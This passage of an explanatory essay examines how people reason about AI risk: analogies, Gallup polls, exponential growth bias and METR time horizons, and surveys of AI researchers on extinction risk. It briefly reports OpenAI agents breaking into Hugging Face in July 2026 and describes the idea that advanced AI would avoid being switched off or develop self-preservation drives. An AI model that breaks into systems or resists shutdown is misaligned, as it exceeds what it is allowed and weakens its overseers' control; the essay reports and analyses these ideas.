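A difference in origin may matter more. AI developers design AI systems, choose what to teach them, and discard the versions they dislike, whereas gorillas did none of this with humans. The comparison with gorillas fails if developers' choices reliably determine what an AI tries to achieve, but much of it still holds if training can produce goals that nobody intended and that testing does not reveal. Researchers can investigate this by studying AI systems.

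### Whether analogies are evidence

Some writers who know these arguments well want fewer comparisons of any kind. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) complains that people constantly mistake analogies for arguments, and often intend them as arguments. A vivid comparison with chimpanzees or aliens can make it seem that someone has a specific, credible model of how AI will behave when no such model exists.

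Barnett also accuses people who worry about AI of a double standard. They are quick to find the flaw when someone compares AI to a toaster or Google Maps. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, has pointed out that programmers wrote the code that determines what Google Maps does, while nobody produces modern AI that way. Barnett agrees that Google Maps is a bad comparison, but asks whether the chimpanzee comparison is much better.

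*Analogy bank for AI safety* uses cigarettes to show how an argument by analogy works. In the example, governments regulate cigarettes because cigarettes may do more harm than good; AI resembles cigarettes in this respect; so governments should regulate AI. The conclusion follows only if the two are alike in the ways that matter. To defend it, someone has to explain why harmful products need regulation and then show that AI is one, after which they no longer need the comparison with cigarettes.

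In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI sorted 55 comparisons into five categories, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025). With so many comparisons available, people can find one that supports almost any conclusion they already hold. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* explains that Maas does not think any one term is strictly right or wrong, but warns that the choice could determine what policy looks like.

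Metaphors that make AI seem less impressive have the same weakness. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" because the models combine words according to probabilities learned from text. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) grants that this literally describes what developers train the models to do. But most people who have used ChatGPT can see that it does much more than repeat its training text.

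The usual reply to criticism of these comparisons is that people cannot avoid making them. An article from the Rockefeller Foundation says that "we cannot help but think in metaphors", and notes that the lead-up to the Vietnam War differed from both Munich and Korea. It advises people to notice what each comparison hides. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that AI risk has no useful reference class, take their timescale from electricity. Their position is consistent, because history contains several slow adoptions of powerful technologies and no human extinctions. But this also makes their precedents much better evidence about the economy than about catastrophe.

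Comparisons can also correct a claim that something is impossible. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, collects historical cases in which patterns that people fear from superintelligence had already caused serious harm. One good case can refute the claim that such a thing never happens, but no number of these cases would show how often it happens, because the author was looking for ones that ended badly.

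*From tools to thieves* (2025) studies the metaphors people choose for AI, because people often struggle to put their views into words. This can show which comparisons people favour, but to learn whether a comparison changes anyone's mind, researchers have to assign people different comparisons at random. The experiments on humanlike language and on the phrase "killer robots" found little or no effect, but they changed only the wording. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons also gives people an argument about arms races, which could have more influence than a label.

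### Gallup's two answers

In June 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between two views of AI. *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?* (2025) reports that 49% called it "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives. Another 49% called it "very different" from earlier advances and a threat to humans and society.

Americans split evenly, but each answer combines an opinion about how unusual AI is with one about whether it is harmful. Neither answer fits people who think AI is very different and wonderful, or those who think it is ordinary and harmful, as leaded petrol was. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have trouble choosing, because they expect a normal technology to bring serious problems such as greater inequality. The result does not show that half of Americans accept the AI risk claim, because "harm" could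 mean anything from lost jobs to extinction.

Some people who see AI as "just the latest" technology still think it important. In the same poll, 56% said that AI would have a bigger impact on society than the internet, and 49% chose "just the latest". Those shares add up to 105%, so at least 5% of respondents must have held both views. A Searchlight Institute survey that August asked people to compare AI with particular inventions. According to AIgazine's *Americans Split 50/50 on AI's Future Impact*, most of the 2,301 respondents ranked AI with the smartphone, while others chose the steam engine, electricity or the digital camera.

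Gallup found its largest difference between people who use generative AI and people who don't. Among daily users, 71% saw AI as just another advance, compared with 35% of those who never used it. Gallup suggests that acceptance may grow as more people use AI. Familiarity might well reassure people, but those who already feared AI may have avoided it, and a single poll cannot separate the two explanations. Even if familiarity does reassure people, they learn little from using a chatbot every day about what an agent might do during a test inside an AI company. In June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, a later Gallup survey of 3,152 adults found that 68% described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025.

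## Straight lines, exponentials and plateaus: guessing where AI is heading

We can't tell from any of these comparisons how capable AI will be in a few years. Most people who guess probably extend recent trends. They do this well when a quantity grows by the same amount each year, but they guess too low when it grows by the same percentage, an error called exponential growth bias. They can also guess too high by assuming that fast growth will continue forever.

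### Guessing the next number

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly figures, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what the figure would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) recount that 90% of participants gave a number less than half the correct one, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

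People can fail at this task by misjudging how fast the series grows, or by judging the growth correctly but continuing the series wrongly. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, attribute the errors mostly to misjudged growth. Participants correctly multiplied at each step, but they typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who used exactly a fifth would multiply by about 1.22 each year instead of 2.72, and would reach about 400 instead of 22,000.

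More data made the guesses worse. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students in Leiden three, five or seven points along the same curves, with 20 seconds for each problem. Students who saw three points gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven. The three-point group was no more sensitive to the growth, but the large jumps between points made them expect a big number. Something similar may happen to people who follow AI closely, because they see a new model every few weeks and each seems only a little better than the last.

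*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) called the 1975 study seriously flawed, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. But later experiments with other designs found the same bias. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, as measurements of AI usually are.

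### A formula for the error

A quantity that grows at a rate *i* per period becomes (1 + *i*)<sup>*t*</sup> times as large after *t* periods. In a common model of the bias, a person perceives this growth as (1 + *i*)<sup>(1 − *θ*)*t*</sup>, where *θ* is the share of the exponent they neglect. They perceive the growth correctly when *θ* = 0 and see none when *θ* = 1. Schonger and Sele (2021) identify this model as a special case of Wagenaar and Sagaria's model in *Intuition and exponential growth*.

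Suppose something doubles three times, making it 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 times as large. A person with *θ* = 0.5 perceives an increase of only 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8 times, which is too low by a factor of about 2.8. After six doublings, the true increase is 64-fold but the person perceives an eightfold one, so the estimate is now too low by a factor of eight.

The economists Stango and Zinman used this idea in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) to explain why some households borrow so much. American surveys in 1977 and 1983 had asked people what they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. If the total is $1,200, the true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays off part of the debt every month. It is tempting to answer 20%, which would be right only if the borrower owed the full $1,000 all year.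 More biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences between them.

Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, point out that this was a single question requiring several steps of arithmetic, and that nobody paid people for a correct answer. They instead paid a representative sample of Americans for accuracy on ten questions and let them use calculators. About a third still ignored compounding entirely, and 96% underestimated it to some degree. Older and better-educated people did no better, and a graph meant to correct the bias had no effect.

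Levy and Tasoff also criticized the formula with *θ*, because it implies that people go wrong after a single period, before anything has compounded. Three-quarters of their sample got the single-period case exactly right. A person who ignores compounding would expect three doublings of 1 to produce 2, 3 and 4 instead of 2, 4 and 8. Their first answer is correct, so they have no warning that their method will fail later.

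### Correcting the error in March 2020

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) studied the bias while COVID-19 cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. They asked Americans recruited online to guess the number of cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses lay close to a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

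In their second experiment, Lammers and colleagues used three sentences to tell a randomly chosen group that cases doubled every three days and that many people forget how the spread speeds up. This group guessed the growth more accurately than a control group and expressed more support for social distancing (*p* = 0.019, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time).

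In the third experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Some participants had to estimate in three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who guessed in one go, and they were also more supportive of distancing (*p* = 0.024). A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, also reports that reducing the bias increased consent to the measures.

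Working in steps had not helped in Wagenaar's experiments, probably because his participants had to work out the growth rate themselves, while Lammers and colleagues supplied it. Schonger and Sele tested how much the form of the rate affects people's guesses. They asked 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities and none in science or mathematics, to imagine a country with 974 infections. One group read that infections grew by 26% a day and the other that they doubled every three days, which is practically the same. After 30 days the country would have about a million infections. The median guess was 15,000 in the group given the daily rate and 256,000 in the group given the doubling time.

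Most of the students guessed too low, and when Schonger and Sele asked them afterwards, most thought the other participants had also guessed too low. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* concludes that being aware of the bias does not prevent it, although some students may have become aware of it only after answering. But when infections doubled only every eight days, the median guess based on the doubling time was 15,000, slightly above the correct 13,000.

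Correcting the bias can also lead people astray. Lammers and colleagues told participants that the number of patients "doubles and keeps doubling every three days". The United States had about 200,000 cases at the end of March, so ten more doublings would have produced over 200 million by the end of April. The actual count was about one million, partly because people had stayed at home. Someone who overcame the bias completely and extended the curve for a month would have overestimated the total by a factor of 200. Expecting April to add as many cases as March would have given a much closer estimate of about 400,000.

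### From minutes to hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the time horizons that people often cite as evidence of exponential progress. It has AI models attempt tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve for how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

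Suppose someone in February 2025 wanted to predict the figure for a leading model a year later. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they would have to extend the trend by a little over 11 months.

| Way of extending the trend | Calculation | Horizon in February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 60 minutes plus about 2.4 minutes a month | About 90 minutes |
| Doubling every seven months | 60 × 2<sup>1.62</sup> | About 185 minutes |
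| Doubling every four months | 60 × 2<sup>2.84</sup> | About 430 minutes |
| METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 | | 719 minutes (11 h 59 min) |

The straight-line forecast was too low by a factor of eight. The horizon had grown twelvefold, so someone with the bias at *θ* = 0.5 would have expected only about three and a half hours, even if they had known the true growth rate in advance. Experts and superforecasters have also underestimated AI's progress on some benchmarks.

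However, the table makes the four-month rate look more predictive than it was. Seven months is METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, but *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gave their estimates of near four months after Opus 4.6 was out. Fitting a known result is much easier than predicting it. A forecaster who had only the figures for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have calculated a doubling every 5.7 months and predicted about four hours. That is much closer than the straight line's prediction, but still only a third of METR's figure.

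The measurements are also uncertain. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) corrected an error that had inflated recent models' figures, lowering some by up to 20%. Another correction of that size would not make the straight-line forecast right, because Opus 4.6's horizon would still be more than nine and a half hours.

More importantly, METR counts a task length as within reach when the model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept from a worker. If we assume for simplicity that a model is equally likely to make a mistake that ruins the task in every hour of work, one that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take just under four hours, and 99% of tasks that take about ten minutes. Someone who needs 99% reliability could therefore use the same model only for tasks of about ten minutes or less. But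 on this assumption, the ten-minute limit doubles whenever the 12-hour one does, so a stricter standard reduces the length of tasks a model can handle without slowing the growth in that length.

METR's tasks also have clear goals and checkable results, unlike much of the work people do over 12 hours. The leading models have nearly reached the limit of what these tasks can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. The time horizon series is therefore poor evidence about whether the growth continued after the spring of 2026.

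### Growth that ends

If a 12-hour horizon doubled every four months for ten years, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person more than six million working years, and nobody knows what such a task would be. Money would also limit the growth. If yearly spending on computers started at $100 billion and doubled every year, it would roughly equal the whole world economy after ten years. The growth has to slow at some point, but figures from its early years are of very little use in predicting when.

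A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years. One that starts the same way but follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31, so an observer with slightly noisy measurements could not tell the two apart. After ten years they are at 1,024 and 506, and after twelve at 4,096 and 804.

This partly excuses people who guess low. Much of the fast growth people see in daily life does level off, and they may have learned to expect that. The excuse is weaker for the students in Leiden, because Wagenaar and Timmers told them to assume that the process "goes on uninhibited".

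Charts with a logarithmic scale correct for the bias but can encourage the opposite error. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people estimated the growth of an epidemic much more accurately from a chart with this scale. Equal distances on it stand for equal multiplications, so steady exponential growth looks like a straight line, which people are good at extending. But a reader can extend the line to 2035 as easily as to next year, without asking what would keep the growth going.

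Self-driving cars are the usual example of a technology that arrived later than its makers promised. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's sister company Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year, but they did not appear.

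A delay like this can occur even while progress is exponential, although people often cite this history to argue that AI progress stalls just before it becomes useful. Suppose a car needs human help once every 100 miles, and that distance doubles every year. After seven years it needs help every 12,800 miles, which would seem nearly perfect to a passenger. If the company wants a million miles between failures before it removes the driver, it has to wait more than 13 years from the start. In the years between, a reasonable observer might conclude that the engineers were stuck.

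So the promises may have failed because people misjudged how reliable a car had to be, as well as how fast the cars would improve. That lesson applies well to AI in medicine or air traffic control, where one mistake can kill, but poorly to break-ins and fraud, because an attacker who can try a thousand times needs only one success.

### The plateau of August 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users found it less impressive than expected. In a New Yorker article that month, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the Georgetown University computer scientist Cal Newport argued that companies no longer got large gains from simply making models bigger, and that refining a model after its initial training might bring only modest ones. He had a specific reason for his doubt, unlike someone who merely finds fast progress hard to believe.

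Capability measurements since then contradict him. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and GPT-5 a score of 150. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) puts OpenAI's newest flagship at 167. The best score therefore rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 16 points a year after Newport's article.

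METR's figures did not show a slowdown even at the time. METR gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes, while doubling every four months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have led to only about 150 minutes by then. Users may have been disappointed because they compared GPT-5 with models that were a few months old and had forgotten what GPT-4 was like in 2023.

Newport's doubts have more support in tests on real research. Ramez Naam (September 2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents unpublished research questions in two case studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they fit the view that AI has improved faster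 at work with a checkable answer than at judging what counts as a good answer. A point on Epoch's index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work, so the index can rise steadily without a steady rise in what people get done.

People who remember this episode may dismiss the next claim of a plateau without reading it. That would be the same mistake as dismissing a warning of catastrophe because earlier warnings were wrong. Claims that AI has stopped improving have been wrong so far, but growth cannot continue at this rate forever, so such a claim will eventually be right.

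### What a rising curve leaves open

METR's figures are good evidence only that AI has improved fast, but a person who looks at them can easily also conclude that it will keep improving fast and become dangerous. To judge whether the improvement will continue, people need to know what drives it, such as computing power, money, data and AI's own contribution to research, and how long each can keep growing. To judge whether AI will be dangerous, they need to know what the systems will try to do and whether people can stop them. Knowing that a model can complete half of all 12-hour programming tasks doesn't help much with either judgment.

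People can hold some of these beliefs without the others. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, accept the first two but not the third. AI can also be dangerous without improving further. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 with the abilities they already had, and people would still have to prevent more break-ins even if AI never improved again.

Assuming that fast progress implies catastrophe causes trouble for both sides. It gives a sceptic a motive to deny the progress, even when the measurements are good. It can also lead a worried person to show a sceptic a steep curve and believe the argument is over, when the sceptic's real objection is that engineers will keep the systems under control.

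The coronavirus experiments avoided this problem because participants already knew that the virus was harmful. More cases meant more sick people, so participants who learned that cases were growing faster than they had thought had an obvious reason to support distancing. A longer time horizon can be helpful or harmful, because it makes an AI model more useful to both honest programmers and criminals. A person who stops underestimating AI's growth could therefore become more worried about it or more eager to buy it. Researchers who showed people METR's figures would have to ask separately how capable they expected AI to become and how dangerous they thought it was. Otherwise, the researchers could mistake a change in people's forecasts for a change in how worried they were.

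## Surveys of AI researchers: how many are worried, and who is not

Surveys of AI researchers cover progress and danger in separate questions. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series. Since 2016, it has asked thousands of researchers when machines will outperform people and how likely AI is to end in disaster. Etzioni's poll, also from 2016, covered only timing.

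### Four rounds

In each round, AI Impacts emailed researchers who had recently published at leading venues. In 2016 and 2022, these venues were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. From 2023 onward, they were six conferences and journals. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, invitations went to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people replied. AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

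| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median probability of extinction or similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | Not asked directly |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

"High-level machine intelligence" means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts calls its 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but that must be a mistake, because its own list shows 2,778 respondents a year earlier.

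The median estimate of the probability of extinction doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion changed much less than this suggests. The average answer to the same question was 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and rose only to 18.3% in 2024. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median a long way. If 52 of 100 researchers say 5% and 48 say 10%, the median is 5%. If three researchers switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the average rises by only 0.15 percentage points.

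The share of researchers who gave at least a given probability is more informative. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

News reports often present the median as a figure that researchers agreed on. Gizmodo headlined an article about the 2023 round *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, but half the researchers gave 5% or less and half gave 5% or more. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called 5% the mean, when the mean was more than three times as high.

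Researchers who give extinction a substantial probability may still worry more about other things. In 2024, 83% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because people's main concerns depend on what they prioritize as well as what they think is probable.

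AI researchers also disagree about what to do. In 2024, 72% wanted more safety research, but 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, and another 34% if it developed more slowly.

### How the wording changes the answer

A 2016 survey asked AI researchers to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on that survey, gives median answers of 20% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a page for betting on the result of a later round of the survey, reproduces the instruction to assume that such machines "will at some point exist".

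From 2022, AI Impacts also asked directly how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Another version of the question specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) added a version with a 100-year limit.

These changes made a moderate difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 37.8% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to the worst of the five outcomes. The share was between 41.2% and 51.4% for the direct questions.

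The answers also break the rule that an event cannot be less probable than one of the ways it could happen. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, but 10% when the question specified loss of control as the cause. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have raised estimates through the availability heuristic.

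Wording has a far greater effect on dates. In 2024, the researchers' median year for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, while their median year for an even chance that every occupation could be automated was 2098. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large.

Similar figures from different surveys can measure different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 9.7% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai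 mare risc al AI*. That 9.7% is a share of respondents, while the 10% from AI Impacts is the probability a typical respondent gave.

### The researchers who did not answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions for the 2023 round and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher believes. He thought almost any result from those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

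He is right about the question with five outcomes. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of the worst outcome if they do, puts the chance of both at only 2.5%. But the direct question about extinction is not conditional on such machines existing, so a sceptic can answer 0%. His complaint about the general framing is harder to dismiss, because someone who has to put a number on extinction may feel that zero is not a serious answer.

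Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because the questions did not say how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation, as she usually does when strangers email her requests for work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people, who get less email, and objected that it left out the main AI ethics conferences.

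Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. Critics had also pointed out that AI Impacts received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has funded campaigns on AI risk. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. Her reply gives some reassurance about bias in the team, but it doesn't show whether the researchers who answered the survey resemble those who didn't.

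Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered how large that problem could be in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers were about three times as likely to reply as unworried ones, a true share of 20% would appear as about 40%. The same correction would reduce the 2024 figure of 51% to about 26%. Nobody knows whether three is the right number. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and those researchers could be more or less worried than average.

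Dietterich also doubted that most respondents do a careful risk analysis before answering. The researchers who ran the survey partly concede this, writing in their paper, which Gizmodo quotes, that nobody should treat experts' predictions as "a reliable guide to objective truth".

### AI as a tool or as an agent

The AI Impacts surveys show how many researchers are worried but little about why the others are not. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied, about 10%. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a scale from one to five.

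Respondents who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". Those who held it were also more likely to want AGI built soon. In the opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", advanced systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously.

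These are clusters of beliefs, not two camps of people. Field counted two beliefs as connected if their correlation was at least 0.25. With a correlation that low, many people could hold beliefs from both clusters.

He found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. If the same people answered all three questions, at least a fifth agreed with both of the first two statements, and some of those who thought AGI was too far away also wanted researchers to be concerned. These views are compatible. Agnes, the bridge designer with a p(doom) of 1%, could want researchers to be concerned and still think the risks overstated. "Catastrophic" also covers disasters far smaller than extinction. Quoting only the 77% or only the 43% gives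 a misleading picture of what these researchers think.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the lack of worry?

Field also asked how well participants knew some terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Another was "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors.

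Field's abstract understates how much the researchers knew about instrumental convergence. He says there that only 21% had heard of it, but in the main text the 21% are those who knew the idea well or fairly well. His table shows that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the other 37% knew at least a little about it.

The least worried participants tended to be the least familiar with these terms. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

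Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. This is possible, but a correlation between familiarity and worry cannot show it. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who spend time with worried colleagues may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry. Similarly, people who can explain the principles of homeopathy are probably more likely than average to believe in it, but unfamiliarity with its terms is not why doctors reject it.

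Safety researchers could also produce much of the pattern, because they know the terms and chose to work on the danger. They made up 9.3% of Field's sample, and most came from a fellowship in Cambridge where Field was also a fellow. The averages he reports for them, such as 1.29 and 1.86, all fit whole-number answers from seven people. An average of 1.29 for "we can always turn off AIs" means none of the seven could have agreed with it.

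About 25 participants knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and 15% of them, about four people, agreed. If the seven safety researchers were among the 25 and none of them agreed, then four of the remaining 18 did, or 22%. At the 41% rate found among less familiar participants, about seven of the 18 would have agreed. The remaining difference is about three people.

Researchers may also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the participants (51%) agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them hardly knew that term. In an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), respondents reported moderate familiarity with AI safety on average, and 68% wanted the field to give it higher priority. That survey defined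 safety broadly, to include making systems more robust and trustworthy. Many researchers may therefore know about and support safety work without knowing the terms used by people who fear extinction.

Field's experiment might have provided better evidence. He randomly assigned participants to read a warning by Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. The warnings produced no clear change in opinion. But only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per text, and they read for a few minutes at most, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

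Some readers rejected what they had read for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar terms. One complained about naive extrapolation from a graph, and said the same logic applied to computer chips would eventually give transistors smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which known physics stops working.

### Where the arguments divide

In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their reactions. According to Field, the researchers preferred technical texts by people in machine learning to philosophical ones. They may have trusted authors from their own field more, or wanted claims they knew how to check.

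Field used 42 of these interviews to write his nine statements. He had the AI model Claude extract the objections and kept the most common ones. His survey could therefore measure how popular the familiar objections were, but it was unlikely to find a rare objection, even if that objection was better than the familiar ones.

Researchers can also study arguments that people have already made in public. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) used AI models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. The models identified 1,943 conclusions and broke the reasoning behind each into premises of five kinds: current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values.

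The conclusions included 209 about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Koçak and colleagues paired each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one from a different speaker, and the models classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. For the effects of AI on jobs, they classified only 37% as contradictory, so optimists and pessimists about work often hold views that could both be true. The disputes about existential risk came mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about causes.

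LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have in the past. Yampolskiy thinks guaranteeing safety would be like writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century. It is hard to explain LeCun's position by saying he doesn't know these arguments, because he has been answering them since at least 2015.

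The guests on one podcast do not represent AI researchers. The method also relies on the models' guesses about what speakers left unsaid, and about three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers, which gives some assurance. But speakers left values unstated more often than anything else, so the analysis may have missed some disagreements about values.

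### How much expertise in building AI should count

People who train AI models can judge better than outsiders whether a safety method is likely to work, or how a system might develop goals nobody intended. But they have no special knowledge of whether society could recover from a failure, because that also depends on governments, companies and attackers. Unlike superforecasters, they have no measured record of good forecasts.

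The AI Impacts surveys give a reason to doubt their forecasts. The median year for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2059 to 2047 between two rounds little more than a year apart. ChatGPT came out in between, so it was reasonable to revise the date, but a well-founded estimate would not have moved twelve years after one product's release. The median probability of extinction stayed at 5% over the same period. If researchers had based that probability partly on how much time people would have to prepare, it should have risen. Many may have been expressing general unease.

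Researchers' views also differ by where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased systems, but some probably joined because they already expected fast progress, and many would profit from it. They are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts sample, because their employers now publish less at the venues that survey draws on.

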